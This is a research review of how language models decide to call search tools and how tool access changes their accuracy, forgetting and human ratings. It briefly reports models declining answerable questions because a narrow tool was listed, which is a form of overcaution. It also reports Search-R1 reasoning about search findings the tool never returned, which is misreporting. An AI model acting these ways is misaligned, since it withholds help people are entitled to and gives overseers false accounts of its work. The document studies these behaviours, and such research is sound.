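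The geometry of the two probes fits their account. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. If the model based its action on the same information as the need probe, the two directions should be similar. They were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, which determine the first word of the response. The same was true in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with a cosine similarity of −0.02 for arithmetic and 0.03 for factual questions (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because hidden states have thousands of dimensions and two probes can make similar predictions from different directions.

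Cheng and colleagues reduced mismatches by forcing the tool token when the probe predicted a need and blocking it otherwise. On factual questions not used to train the probe, mismatches fell from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. In arithmetic, they fell from 41.6% to 9.4% and from 37.8% to 14.8%, respectively. The remaining mismatches are the probe's errors, since the model always followed it. Cheng and colleagues do not report whether the answers became more accurate.

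Asking the models directly worked less well. When Cheng and colleagues first asked for a yes or no on whether a tool was necessary, the replies matched the labels poorly, and Llama-3.1-8B said "no" to every factual question. Compared with just giving the models the question, asking first also reversed their subsequent decision to call a tool on 18–49% of questions, depending on the model and task.

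### What else moves the tool token

Besides need, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) find in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* that the format of the prompt and the verb in the request strongly influence the decision. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B in a mode without written reasoning, where the first token shows whether the model will call a tool.

They began with coding tasks and found pairs of prompts that differed in a single verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They averaged the difference between the two hidden states at layer 24 over 300 pairs to get what they call the tool-call vector. Adding it to the hidden state made the model call a tool on all 200 held-out "discuss" prompts, and subtracting it prevented the call on all the "write" prompts.

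The vector also worked for search. Gong and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of prompts each for web search, database queries and sending email, adjusting its strength for each task. Adding the vector always produced a call and subtracting it always prevented one, while a random vector of the same strength changed nothing. It was less reliable in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. There, adding it produced a call at 70% of the points where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it prevented 37% of calls.

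Much of the tendency to call a tool came from the part of the prompt that shows how to format a call. With the full prompt, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutrally worded requests and 0.004 for requests to discuss or analyze. Removing the formatting instructions lowered it to almost zero for both, while keeping only those instructions, with no description of the tool, raised it above 0.99 for both. Gong and colleagues conclude that the formatting instructions create a default tendency to call, which verbs like "discuss" suppress.

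None of this depends on what the model knows. A user who asks an assistant to "discuss" yesterday's election result needs a search as much as one who asks it to "find" the result, but the wording alone could change whether the assistant searches. Gong and colleagues selected pairs in which the verb did change the decision, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also did not test whether the calls were appropriate. Still, the findings are another reason to test several wordings of each request and to retest whenever the prompt's tool instructions change.

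### Searching on after useless results

After every set of results, the model decides again whether to search. If a source keeps returning nothing useful, another search becomes less likely to help, and the model should eventually answer from memory or decline. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stop searching when this happens. They wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the main runs but did not deposit them with an outside registry.

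They gave seven agents questions from HotpotQA, a small set of documents to search and a limit of eight actions. In one condition, the search tool failed throughout, returning only paragraphs from unrelated questions. To find out how an agent judged each result, they copied the conversation and asked the copy for one word, "useful" or "useless", so that asking could not influence the agent's next action.

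The agents described the failing tool's results as useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped and answered on only 1 of 292 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on only 1 of 284. When Zhang and colleagues forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it got 114 right, so it could often have answered from memory.

After five useless results, the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters succeeded 15–17% of the time if they answered and at most 7% of the time if they continued. The tool did recover in some conditions, so continuing might have been reasonable for agents that expected it to recover. But the models' stated expectations did not explain their actions. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B rated its chances higher if it answered immediately, but it did so at only 32 of them.

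Instructions affected the timing of the agents' stopping more than their reasons for stopping. The smaller models mostly answered on the last action when told that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit to sixteen, these models waited until the sixteenth action to answer and made about twice as many calls, with no gain in accuracy. Some models partly followed a written rule to answer after five useless results. The smaller models did not stop in response to a running count of useless results when they were shown one.

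Zhang and colleagues then had the software enforce the rule, so that once the agent had judged five results useless, it had to answer. The table compares average accuracy across six conditions, including ones in which tools worked, failed or recovered.

| Model | No help | Told the limit | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
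| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% |

Telling a model its limit gave about the same accuracy as enforcing the rule, and much higher accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, which otherwise tended to answer too early. The enforced rule has the advantage that its stopping point doesn't change with the limit. The rule needs a judgment after each result, but for three of these four models the software could read that judgment from the agent's own reasoning without an extra question.

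To test whether stopping depended on the evidence, Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step, some with only useless results and others that had found something useful. Without help, none of the four open models was more likely to stop when all its results had been useless. The finding held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task. Because unrelated paragraphs are easy to recognize, they also tried results that were on topic but did not contain the answer. The agents called 76–97% of these results useless, but after five in a row they still stopped to answer on only 5–21% of questions.

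Search-R1, which was trained to search, still often kept searching when the tool failed. It answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions, but used up its whole limit on 45%. Written reasoning led Qwen3-32B to the opposite mistake of stopping too early. In its reasoning mode, it answered from memory on 97% of questions when the tool failed throughout, but when the tool recovered after two failures, it answered before seeing any real result on 47%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. Even so, it ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer. Enforcing the rule raised its accuracy with a failing tool from 40% to 51%.

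## What does a search tool do to answers that do not need it?

MiniMax wanted search to improve its assistant without weakening it on other tasks, but it published no scores that show whether it succeeded. A search tool can worsen answers that don't need it in three ways. Training a model to use the tool changes its parameters, which may weaken unrelated abilities. Listing the tool in the prompt may change how the model responds, even if it never calls the tool. And if the model searches, irrelevant or misleading results may lead it to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have been right.

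These causes need different remedies, so a developer should measure them separately. One way is to put the same questions, none of which need a search, to a model under four conditions:

| Condition | Cause of any change from the row above |
|---|---|
| Original model, no tool | – |
| Trained model, no tool | Training |
| Trained model, tool listed but calls blocked | The tool's presence in the prompt |
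| Trained model, free to call the tool | The calls and their results |

*PRIOR* (2026) shows how easily a developer could confuse these causes. It compares three models, each fine-tuned differently for tool use, on five benchmarks with and without a tool. One averaged 43.5% with the tool and 63.5% without it. A developer who tested this model only with the tool on might have blamed training for a 20-point loss that disappears when the tool is off. After reinforcement learning, the same model scored 66.2% with the tool and 68.9% without it.

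### What training does to other abilities

In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), who work on Tencent's assistant Yuanbao, used GRPO to train the company's Hunyuan3 model on search tasks alone. Its average reward on five in-house search tests rose from 0.42 to 0.64, but its scores fell on 15 of 18 general benchmarks. The team then tried two ways of adding general tasks to the training.

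| Training | Average of 18 benchmarks | GPQA Diamond (science) | BBEH Mini (reasoning) | AIME25 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.9 | 73.2 | 40.2 | 62.0 |
| Search tasks only | 36.9 | 70.0 | 34.6 | 59.0 |
| Search and general tasks, both with GRPO | 36.8 | 73.6 | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Search with GRPO, general tasks with distillation | 40.9 | 76.6 | 47.9 | 66.3 |

Many of the losses are small. The three-point loss on AIME25, for instance, is about one problem. The number of benchmarks where scores fell is stronger evidence than any single result, although some of these benchmarks overlap because two of the mathematics sets appear in both English and Chinese.

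Adding general tasks with ordinary rewards did not raise the average, but distillation did, and search scores stayed about the same. In distillation, the model writes its own response to a general task, and an expert model for that subject calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for each token is the natural log of the ratio of the expert's probability to the model's. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.5, the signal is +0.47 when the expert gives it 0.8 and −1.61 when the expert gives it 0.1. The model gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives it one score for the whole response.

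Some of this recovery may come from practice on similar questions. The Yuanbao team trained the science expert partly on GPQA, the set from which GPQA Diamond is drawn, and the mathematics expert partly on AIME problems. The improvement therefore doesn't show that distillation restored exactly the abilities that search training had weakened.

Reinforcement learning caused these losses even though it usually does less damage than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools with each method, under many settings. With reinforcement learning, the model's scores on six general benchmarks barely changed as its tool use improved. With SFT, those scores dropped, and dropped fastest as the model approached its best tool-use scores.

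Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict this forgetting from how far training had moved the model's outputs on the new task. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π₀(*y*) ln(π₀(*y*) / π(*y*)),

where π₀(*y*) is the original model's probability of giving response *y* and π(*y*) is the trained model's. Suppose the original model searches 30% of the time. Counting only the choice between searching and answering, training it to search 60% of the time gives a divergence of 0.18, and training it to search 95% of the time gives 1.50. If forgetting follows this measure, a model trained to search almost always risks losing more of its other abilities than one trained to search selectively.

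KL only partly predicts forgetting. A curve based on KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models (R² = 0.71), and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also finds that the prediction is incomplete. In its experiments with a small Qwen model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original model's internal circuits than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

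Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, traced the advantage of reinforcement learning to its training data. Because the model trains on responses it has just written, each update starts from something it was already likely to write. They also tried SFT on the original model's own correct responses, a form of the rejection sampling described earlier, but this still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Sampling new responses at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially.

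Their tasks were instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, so the result may not carry over fully to search. If it does, a developer who fine-tunes on search examples should have the current model rewrite them before each training pass, and should be careful with examples from another model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that examples written by a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored higher on GPQA Diamond than the models trained with reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning does not always do worse.

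Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point, but it isn't guaranteed to. Long training on search alone may have moved Hunyuan3 far enough from there to weaken its other abilities.

Several groups have fine-tuned models for tool use with little or no loss of general ability. *FinToolSyn* (2026) reports changes of at most two points in school mathematics, coding and general knowledge after training on financial tools. *GenesisFunc* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model matched the original Qwen3-8B on most of five general benchmarks. In *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025), a fine-tuned Qwen model improved on every test, gaining four points on a set of reasoning tasks. However, each team tested its own training data, and used easier benchmarks than the Yuanbao team did. Those benchmarks may be less sensitive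 to a small loss.

At the other extreme, *ToolWeaver* (2026) tested ToolGen, a method that gives every tool its own new token. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way cut its average score on six general benchmarks from 66.8% to 43.9%. Its MMLU score fell from 62.2% to 23.5%, which is no better than guessing among four options. ToolWeaver's own method, which represents the tools with far fewer new tokens, averaged 58.4%. These results show how much tool training can damage a model, but they are no reason to avoid special tokens in an assistant that only searches, since it needs just a few.

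### What a listed tool does before the model calls it

A tool can also change answers without any training. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Tools Get in the Way* with 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects. In each pair, one question needs the subject's tool and the other is a simple question the tool cannot answer. For weather, the tool looks up current conditions, and one simple question is which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

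Six models answered the simple questions with no tool and then with the tool listed. Their average fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. The last column of the table gives the results after Paturi and colleagues added an instruction explaining that the tool was optional.

| Model | Right, no tool | Right, tool listed | Called the tool | Right, tool listed with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
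| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Unnecessary calls cannot explain most of Flash-Lite's losses. It lost 380 correct answers but called the tool only 39 times, so at least 341 of the losses involved no call. By the same calculation, at least 489 of the 1,056 answers lost across all six models (46%) involved no call. In one case, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but with the weather tool listed, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

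Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat the tool's scope as a limit on what they may answer. The results by subject fit this explanation. The median model answered only 37% of the questions about indefinite integrals with a tool for definite integrals, but 91% of the questions about units of measurement with a unit converter. Size and general ability do not explain the differences between models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost almost none.

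In the added instruction, Paturi and colleagues tell the model that tools are optional and do not limit its general knowledge. The instruction raised the average to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. On questions that did need the tool, GPT-OSS 20B called it 72.4% of the time, down from 94.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's right answers on these questions fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, while Llama's rose from 35.0% to 87.2%.

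An earlier successful use of the tool in the same conversation helped the models recover 410 of the 1,056 lost answers, but it also made them lose 232 others that they had still been getting right. A developer who tests only single questions would miss both changes.

The experiment's tools were narrow lookups and calculators, such as a currency converter and a database of species. A web search tool covers almost every subject, so a model has less reason to treat it as a limit. If Paturi and colleagues' explanation is right, listing web search should do less harm, but they did not test it. All six models also date from 2025 or earlier, and each answered every question only once per condition.

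In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss with a tool that was relevant but unnecessary. They gave 16 models school mathematics problems from GSM8K, first without a tool and then with a Python interpreter. They called a problem "simple" for a model if the model solved it without the tool in at least four of eight attempts.

| Group of models | Simple problems, no tool | Simple problems, tool available | Tool calls per problem |
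|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial and other frontier models | 93.2% | 86.4% | 0.53 |
| Models trained to use tools with reinforcement learning | 93.2% | 89.9% | 1.42 |
| General open models | 95.8% | 81.3% | 0.86 |

Part of this loss probably comes from how Zeng and colleagues chose the simple problems. They appear to have used the same eight attempts to select the problems and to calculate the scores without a tool, which favors problems on which the model was lucky. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, with or without the tool. If the problem passes the selection, the model will have solved it in 61% of those attempts on average, so a tool with no effect would seem to lower the score by 11 points. This effect is much smaller for problems that a model nearly always solves, and it cannot explain the largest losses, such as the fall from 88.6% to 39.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama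 model.

A second analysis largely avoids this issue because Zeng and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per problem to estimate what each model could do alone. Having the tool lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on problems it solved more than about 80% of the time without it. The model still averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time alone.

Some of the losses again seem too large to come from the calls alone. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per simple problem and lost 4.3 points. For calls to explain the whole loss, they would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one in at least 43% of the attempts that included a call. Selection may account for part of the loss, but the tool's presence may also have changed how the model worked.

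Zeng and colleagues reduced tool use in two ways. They trained models on pairs of solutions to the same problem, teaching them to prefer the one with fewer tool calls. This cut calls by 23% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for ReTool-32B, and accuracy rose for both models. They also subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct solution. This cut a 7-billion-parameter model's calls from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem and lowered its average accuracy by about one point.

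A penalty of 0.05 per search lowered the score of Lin and colleagues' model on factual questions by almost five points. Zeng and colleagues' penalty was milder in relative terms, because a wrong answer earned −1 rather than 0. The difference in tasks may matter more, though, because a model can often do arithmetic without Python but cannot work out a fact it never learned.

### What irrelevant results do

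Searching can spoil a good answer, as it did for many of the descriptions in Wu, Lee and colleagues' experiment. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports a case in which a model had memorized the correct value of an identifier, but the system used a different value from a web search in its calculation. In other cases, the searches found nothing and the model gave no answer, although it might have answered correctly from memory without tools.

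A search tool is most likely to worsen the answers of models that already know a good deal. *AgentHop* (2026) tested 19 models on multiple-choice questions about scientific papers, with seven tools and with none. Models that did poorly from memory gained most from the tools, and three models scored lower with them than without.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed search tools from frontier models and found that they could still answer a substantial fraction of the questions in existing search benchmarks. According to Tokenfeed's *AI search agents are mostly agreeing with themselves*, a news summary of this research, every model did worse with a search index stripped of the supporting documents than with no search. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* adds that more than half of the agents' queries came from their own reasoning, not from earlier results. An agent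 that searches to confirm a correct guess may abandon that guess when it finds no support.

Questions that nobody can answer need no search either. Xie and colleagues built a benchmark, OverSearchQA, to study them. They paired unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning, so that a model could not easily tell them apart by subject or style. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" is paired with "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?"

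With search, the share of answerable questions the models answered correctly rose by 13.3 percentage points, but the share of unanswerable questions they properly declined fell by 7.0 points. Xie and colleagues report these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, relative to the starting scores.

Xie and colleagues also measure efficiency with tokens per correctness (TPC):

TPC = total cost / number of correct responses

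Tokens per correct response (TPC) is the number of tokens the model generates, plus 0.25 for each input token and 500 for each search, divided by the number of correct responses. A response is correct if it gives the right answer or properly refuses. Average TPC doubled with search, from 382 to 765.

Half of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable, so the overall share of correct responses rose only from 55.1% to 58.3% with search. The cost per question rose from roughly 210 to 445 units, or about 7,500 units for each additional correct response. Search would look better in ordinary use, where fewer questions are unanswerable.

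TPC is also a poor guide to whether a model should search, because it leaves out the value of a right answer. Suppose answering the question about the metal price takes 110 units from memory and 1,050 with a search first. With the probabilities of a correct answer used earlier, 0.30 from memory and 0.80 after a search, TPC is 367 for answering from memory and 1,313 for searching. Answering from memory therefore scores better, although that answer would be wrong 70% of the time. TPC is more useful for comparing systems with similar accuracy. For example, raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased TPC from 517 to 1,492, while overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 60.0%.

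Useless and misleading search results seem to do different kinds of harm. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, six models kept searching and TPC rose to 3.6 times its previous level. But their accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, and their rate of proper refusals hardly changed. Live web search gave the best accuracy on answerable questions, at 72.3%, but lowered proper refusals from 50.2% to 46.5%.

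A likely reason is that web pages often seem to support an answer even when none exists. The models declined to answer unanswerable questions only 16–20% of the time when all the retrieved documents appeared to support some answer, compared with 89–99% when all of them indicated that there was no answer. The two groups contained different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. When Xie and colleagues added ten documents per question saying that it could not be answered, refusals of unanswerable questions rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search engine ranked these documents too low.

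Changing the prompt worked better. Giving models examples of when to decline raised proper refusals from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%.

### A search tool that reports failure

Most search tools return their best matches even when none of them contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when the tool instead reports that it found nothing reliable. They took 557 questions answerable from a copy of Wikipedia and deleted the passages that contained the answers. In one condition the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual, and in another it returned a short message that it had no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

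| Model | Declined, usual results | Declined, failure message | Right from memory, failure message | Wrong, failure message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 33% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 45% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 94% |

These figures give two question sets equal weight. Across the first three models, the message raised the share of questions they declined from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. When the models received the usual results, many of their wrong answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments also recognized useless results but usually kept searching, so an explicit message from the tool can influence a model more than its own judgment of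 the results.

Search-R1 searched more often after the message and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong attempts, its reasoning described findings the tool had never returned. Its training rewarded only right answers, so it was never rewarded for replying "unknown".

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 usually answered from memory, and whether that was a mistake depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Together they were right 39% of the time and wrong 43% of the time. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and declining scores zero, they averaged 0.39 − 0.43*k* points, so answering beat declining when *k* was below about 0.9. The threshold is probably somewhat higher, because the automatic scoring counted some right answers as wrong. These models responded more to the system prompt. An instruction to say "unknown" unless the results supported an answer raised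 the share of questions they declined from 1.4% to 17.3%.

The wording of the message mattered too. Among the Qwen models and Haiku, adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised the share of declined questions to 92.5%. Returning the usual passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant raised it only to 29.2%.

In the main tests, the tool had information about which questions no longer had an answer in the index, which a real search tool would not have. Chandradevan and colleagues also tried detectors that used the search results instead. When Qwen3-8B was searching, a simple detector based on the search engine's relevance scores reported failure on only 16–37% of the questions without an answer in the index. A language model used as a judge caught 61–71% of them, but it also reported failure on 28–34% of the questions that did have an answer in the index.

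## Do people rate answers higher when the model searches?

MiniMax judged its search training by asking people to rate the answers, and reported a rise from 58% to 71.5%. Whether such a rise means better answers depends on what people reward. The main public evidence on this comes from Search Arena, a website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and vote for the answer they prefer. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries, and only 19.3% of their requests asked for a single fact. The rest asked for things like summaries, analysis, recommendations and creative writing.

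### How votes become scores

Each voter sees two answers side by side and can choose either one, call a tie or mark both as bad. King, Miroyan and Wu write in *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference* that people vote for the responses they find "most helpful, trustworthy, or insightful". A voter knows what the question was for but may not know the right answer.

Three experts also judged 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement reflects taste, but some is probably noise, which makes real differences look smaller. If 32% of votes went to the worse answer, a model with the better answer on 60% of requests would win only 54% of the votes.

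Miroyan and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each language model's strength from the votes. The difference between two strengths determines the chance that one language model beats the other, using the same formula that Agarwal and colleagues apply to reward-model scores. The estimated strengths are those that make the observed votes most probable. Two language models can be ranked even if no one voted between them, as long as both were compared with some of the same models. Miroyan and colleagues rescale the strengths to the Elo points used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search scored 1,151 and GPT-4o mini with search scored 973, so Gemini should win 74% of the time.

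To study what voters reward, Miroyan and colleagues add a term β*d* to the difference in strength between the two models. Here *d* is the normalized difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For length, β is 0.334, so when the models are equally strong and *d* is 1, the longer answer should win 58% of the time.

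### One model, with and without search

Nearly all Search Arena votes compare two models that can both search, so they cannot show whether search itself helps. Miroyan and colleagues ran a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, a Google model from March 2025. In Text Arena, the site's general chat section, they compared the model with search to the same model without it. In Search Arena, they compared the version without search to the other models, all of which could search.

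| Setting | Search won | No search won | Ties | Search's share of decided votes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 143 | 156 | 245 | 48% (42–54%) |
| Search setting | 126 | 90 | 99 | 58% (52–65%) |

The two versions did about equally well in general chat, but the version without search lost in the search setting. The second comparison probably understates the value of search, because the opponents were different and mostly weaker models. Gemini with search had the highest score on the site, which implies it would beat an average opponent 63% of the time. Without search, it won 42% of its decided votes. The gap is a rough estimate, since the mix of opponents and the treatment of ties may differ.

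Miroyan and colleagues also used a language model to sort the requests by type. The next table lists the types for which they report a p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if voters had no real preference.

| Type of request | Setting | Version preferred | Published p | Doubled p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lookup | General chat | Search | 0.012 | 0.024 |
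| Information synthesis | General chat | Search | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| Text processing | General chat | No search | 0.077 | 0.15 |
| Factual lookup | Search setting | Search | 0.00006 | 0.0001 |
| Information synthesis | Search setting | Search | 0.092 | 0.18 |

The last column is there because the published p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in one direction. For the two settings overall, Miroyan and colleagues report 0.244 and 0.009, which match one-sided tests of the vote counts. Two-sided tests give 0.49 and 0.017. A one-sided test is suitable when the direction was predicted in advance, but in general chat the favored direction varies by type of request. If the p-values for each type are also one-sided, doubling them approximates two-sided tests, which are fairer here.

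Search's advantage on factual lookups is unlikely to be luck. With eight types of request, chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.024 or lower about 18% of the time, but the result in the search setting is much stronger. The loss on text processing, such as translating and summarizing, is much less certain, because chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.15 or lower nearly three-quarters of the time.

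If the loss is real, formatting may explain it. On text-processing requests, 74% of answers from the version without search used lists, headings or similar structure, compared with 56% from the version with search, though this difference could also be chance (p = 0.1). In general chat, a large share of the votes on analysis, creative writing and guidance were ties.

### Does search leave general chat unharmed?

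Miroyan and colleagues conclude that web search "does not degrade" performance in general chat, but on a 2026 poster they write more cautiously that it "usually won't hurt". The votes support the cautious wording better, because failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

Across all 544 comparisons, the version with search had a win rate 2.4 percentage points below its loss rate. The 95% interval runs from a net loss of 8.6 points to a net gain of 3.8, so the data are compatible with a modest loss. If the version with search truly won 47% of decided votes, a test would need about 2,200 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but this one had 299.

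The overall result also combines requests where search helped and requests where it may have hurt. Voters favored search on factual lookups and information synthesis, but search lost by 13 votes overall, so it must have lost by more than 13 on the other types combined. Those other types least often need a search, and they are the ones MiniMax wanted to protect. The loss on them could still be due to chance, and dividing the data after seeing the results tends to exaggerate such patterns.

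A model that has search available also doesn't always use it. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 13,929 Search Arena answers from March and April 2025. The logs record no website visits for 34% of the Gemini models' answers, though the logs may be incomplete. The share was probably higher in general chat, where fewer requests need current information. If half of the decided votes in general chat compared two answers written without a search, and those votes split evenly, the version with search available would have won only 46% of the decided votes when it did search.

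For a developer who lets the model choose whether to search, comparing search available with search unavailable is still the right test, but it doesn't show what would happen if the model searched on every request.

The result is evidence against a large loss. In Paturi and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its right answers to simple questions when a narrow tool appeared in its prompt. A loss that large across general chat would fall far outside the interval. This supports the idea that a model is less likely to treat web search as a limit on what it may answer. But Miroyan and colleagues tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old, and other models may behave differently.

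They also hid the search version's citations in general chat so that the links would not sway voters. The test therefore compares the answers' content more cleanly, but it is a worse guide to how people would rate a product that shows its sources.

### What voters reward

In Search Arena, longer answers and answers with more citations tend to win more votes. The table shows the expected win rate for an answer that leads by one unit of normalized difference in either measure when the two models are otherwise equal.

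| Feature | Coefficient (β) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all requests | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | 57% |

The last two rows are the main reason not to treat votes as a measure of correctness. Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations, had a language model split the answers into claims, and checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. In an answer about a metal's price falling in New Delhi, a link to a general page about gold would apparently help nearly as much as a link to that day's market report. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

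Citations could therefore account for some of the 126–90 result in the search setting, where the version without search had none. At 0.209 per unit, a citation lead of 1.6 units would account for the whole margin. But the number of citations mattered most on requests for analysis, while the advantage of search was clearest on factual lookups, which suggests that the content of the answers mattered too.

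More retrieval can raise ratings in the same way. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its comparisons with a setting that took in more web text and 57.6% with the medium setting. The larger setting also produced longer answers with more citations. When Miroyan and colleagues adjusted for length, number of citations and type of source, the scores of Perplexity's top three models moved much closer together. As with reward models, adjusting for length may also remove some real differences in quality from the scores.

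These coefficients can't show that citations cause people to prefer an answer. An answer with many claims tends to have more citations of every kind, and people may prefer it for the claims.

### Experiments on citations and trust

Two randomized experiments avoid this problem. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked any questions they liked and saw answers from GPT-4 with zero, one or five citations. GPT-4 wrote each answer before the software searched for pages to cite, so the search could not have improved the text. People still trusted the answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Trust rose even when the links came from other participants' questions, though by less than with relevant links.

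Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and those who checked tended to trust the answer less.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. They used text from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules, and varied whether it included reference links. The links raised trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones.

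In a more recent user study, reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people also rarely checked references. They hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of any system tested. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references.

These experiments measured trust rather than preference between answers, but they still show that an assistant could get higher ratings by attaching sources to answers it could have given from memory. A developer who used such ratings to decide how often the model should search would overestimate the benefit of searching.

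### Do experts judge differently?

People who know a subject seem to judge answers more strictly. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions and found that the researchers preferred answers with relevant, correctly attributed citations. Answer length also mattered less to them, with a coefficient of 0.141.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of these comparisons, in which both answers had citations and drew on the same retrieved documents. The analysis adjusted for which models wrote the answers and how much unique content each contained. A lead of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar lead in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Length had no significant effect. Experts who can follow the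 citations may see repeated ones as clutter.

Hou and colleagues then had four language models judge the same pairs. Skywork-Critic, the only one trained as a reward model, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations. So not every reward model favors searched answers for their citations.

Showing the basis for an answer can also help people judge it. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. Explanations of the answers' sources, factual grounding or coverage guided people toward the better one, though clarity, practical usefulness and prior knowledge also influenced their choices.

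### Newer votes and the missing field experiment

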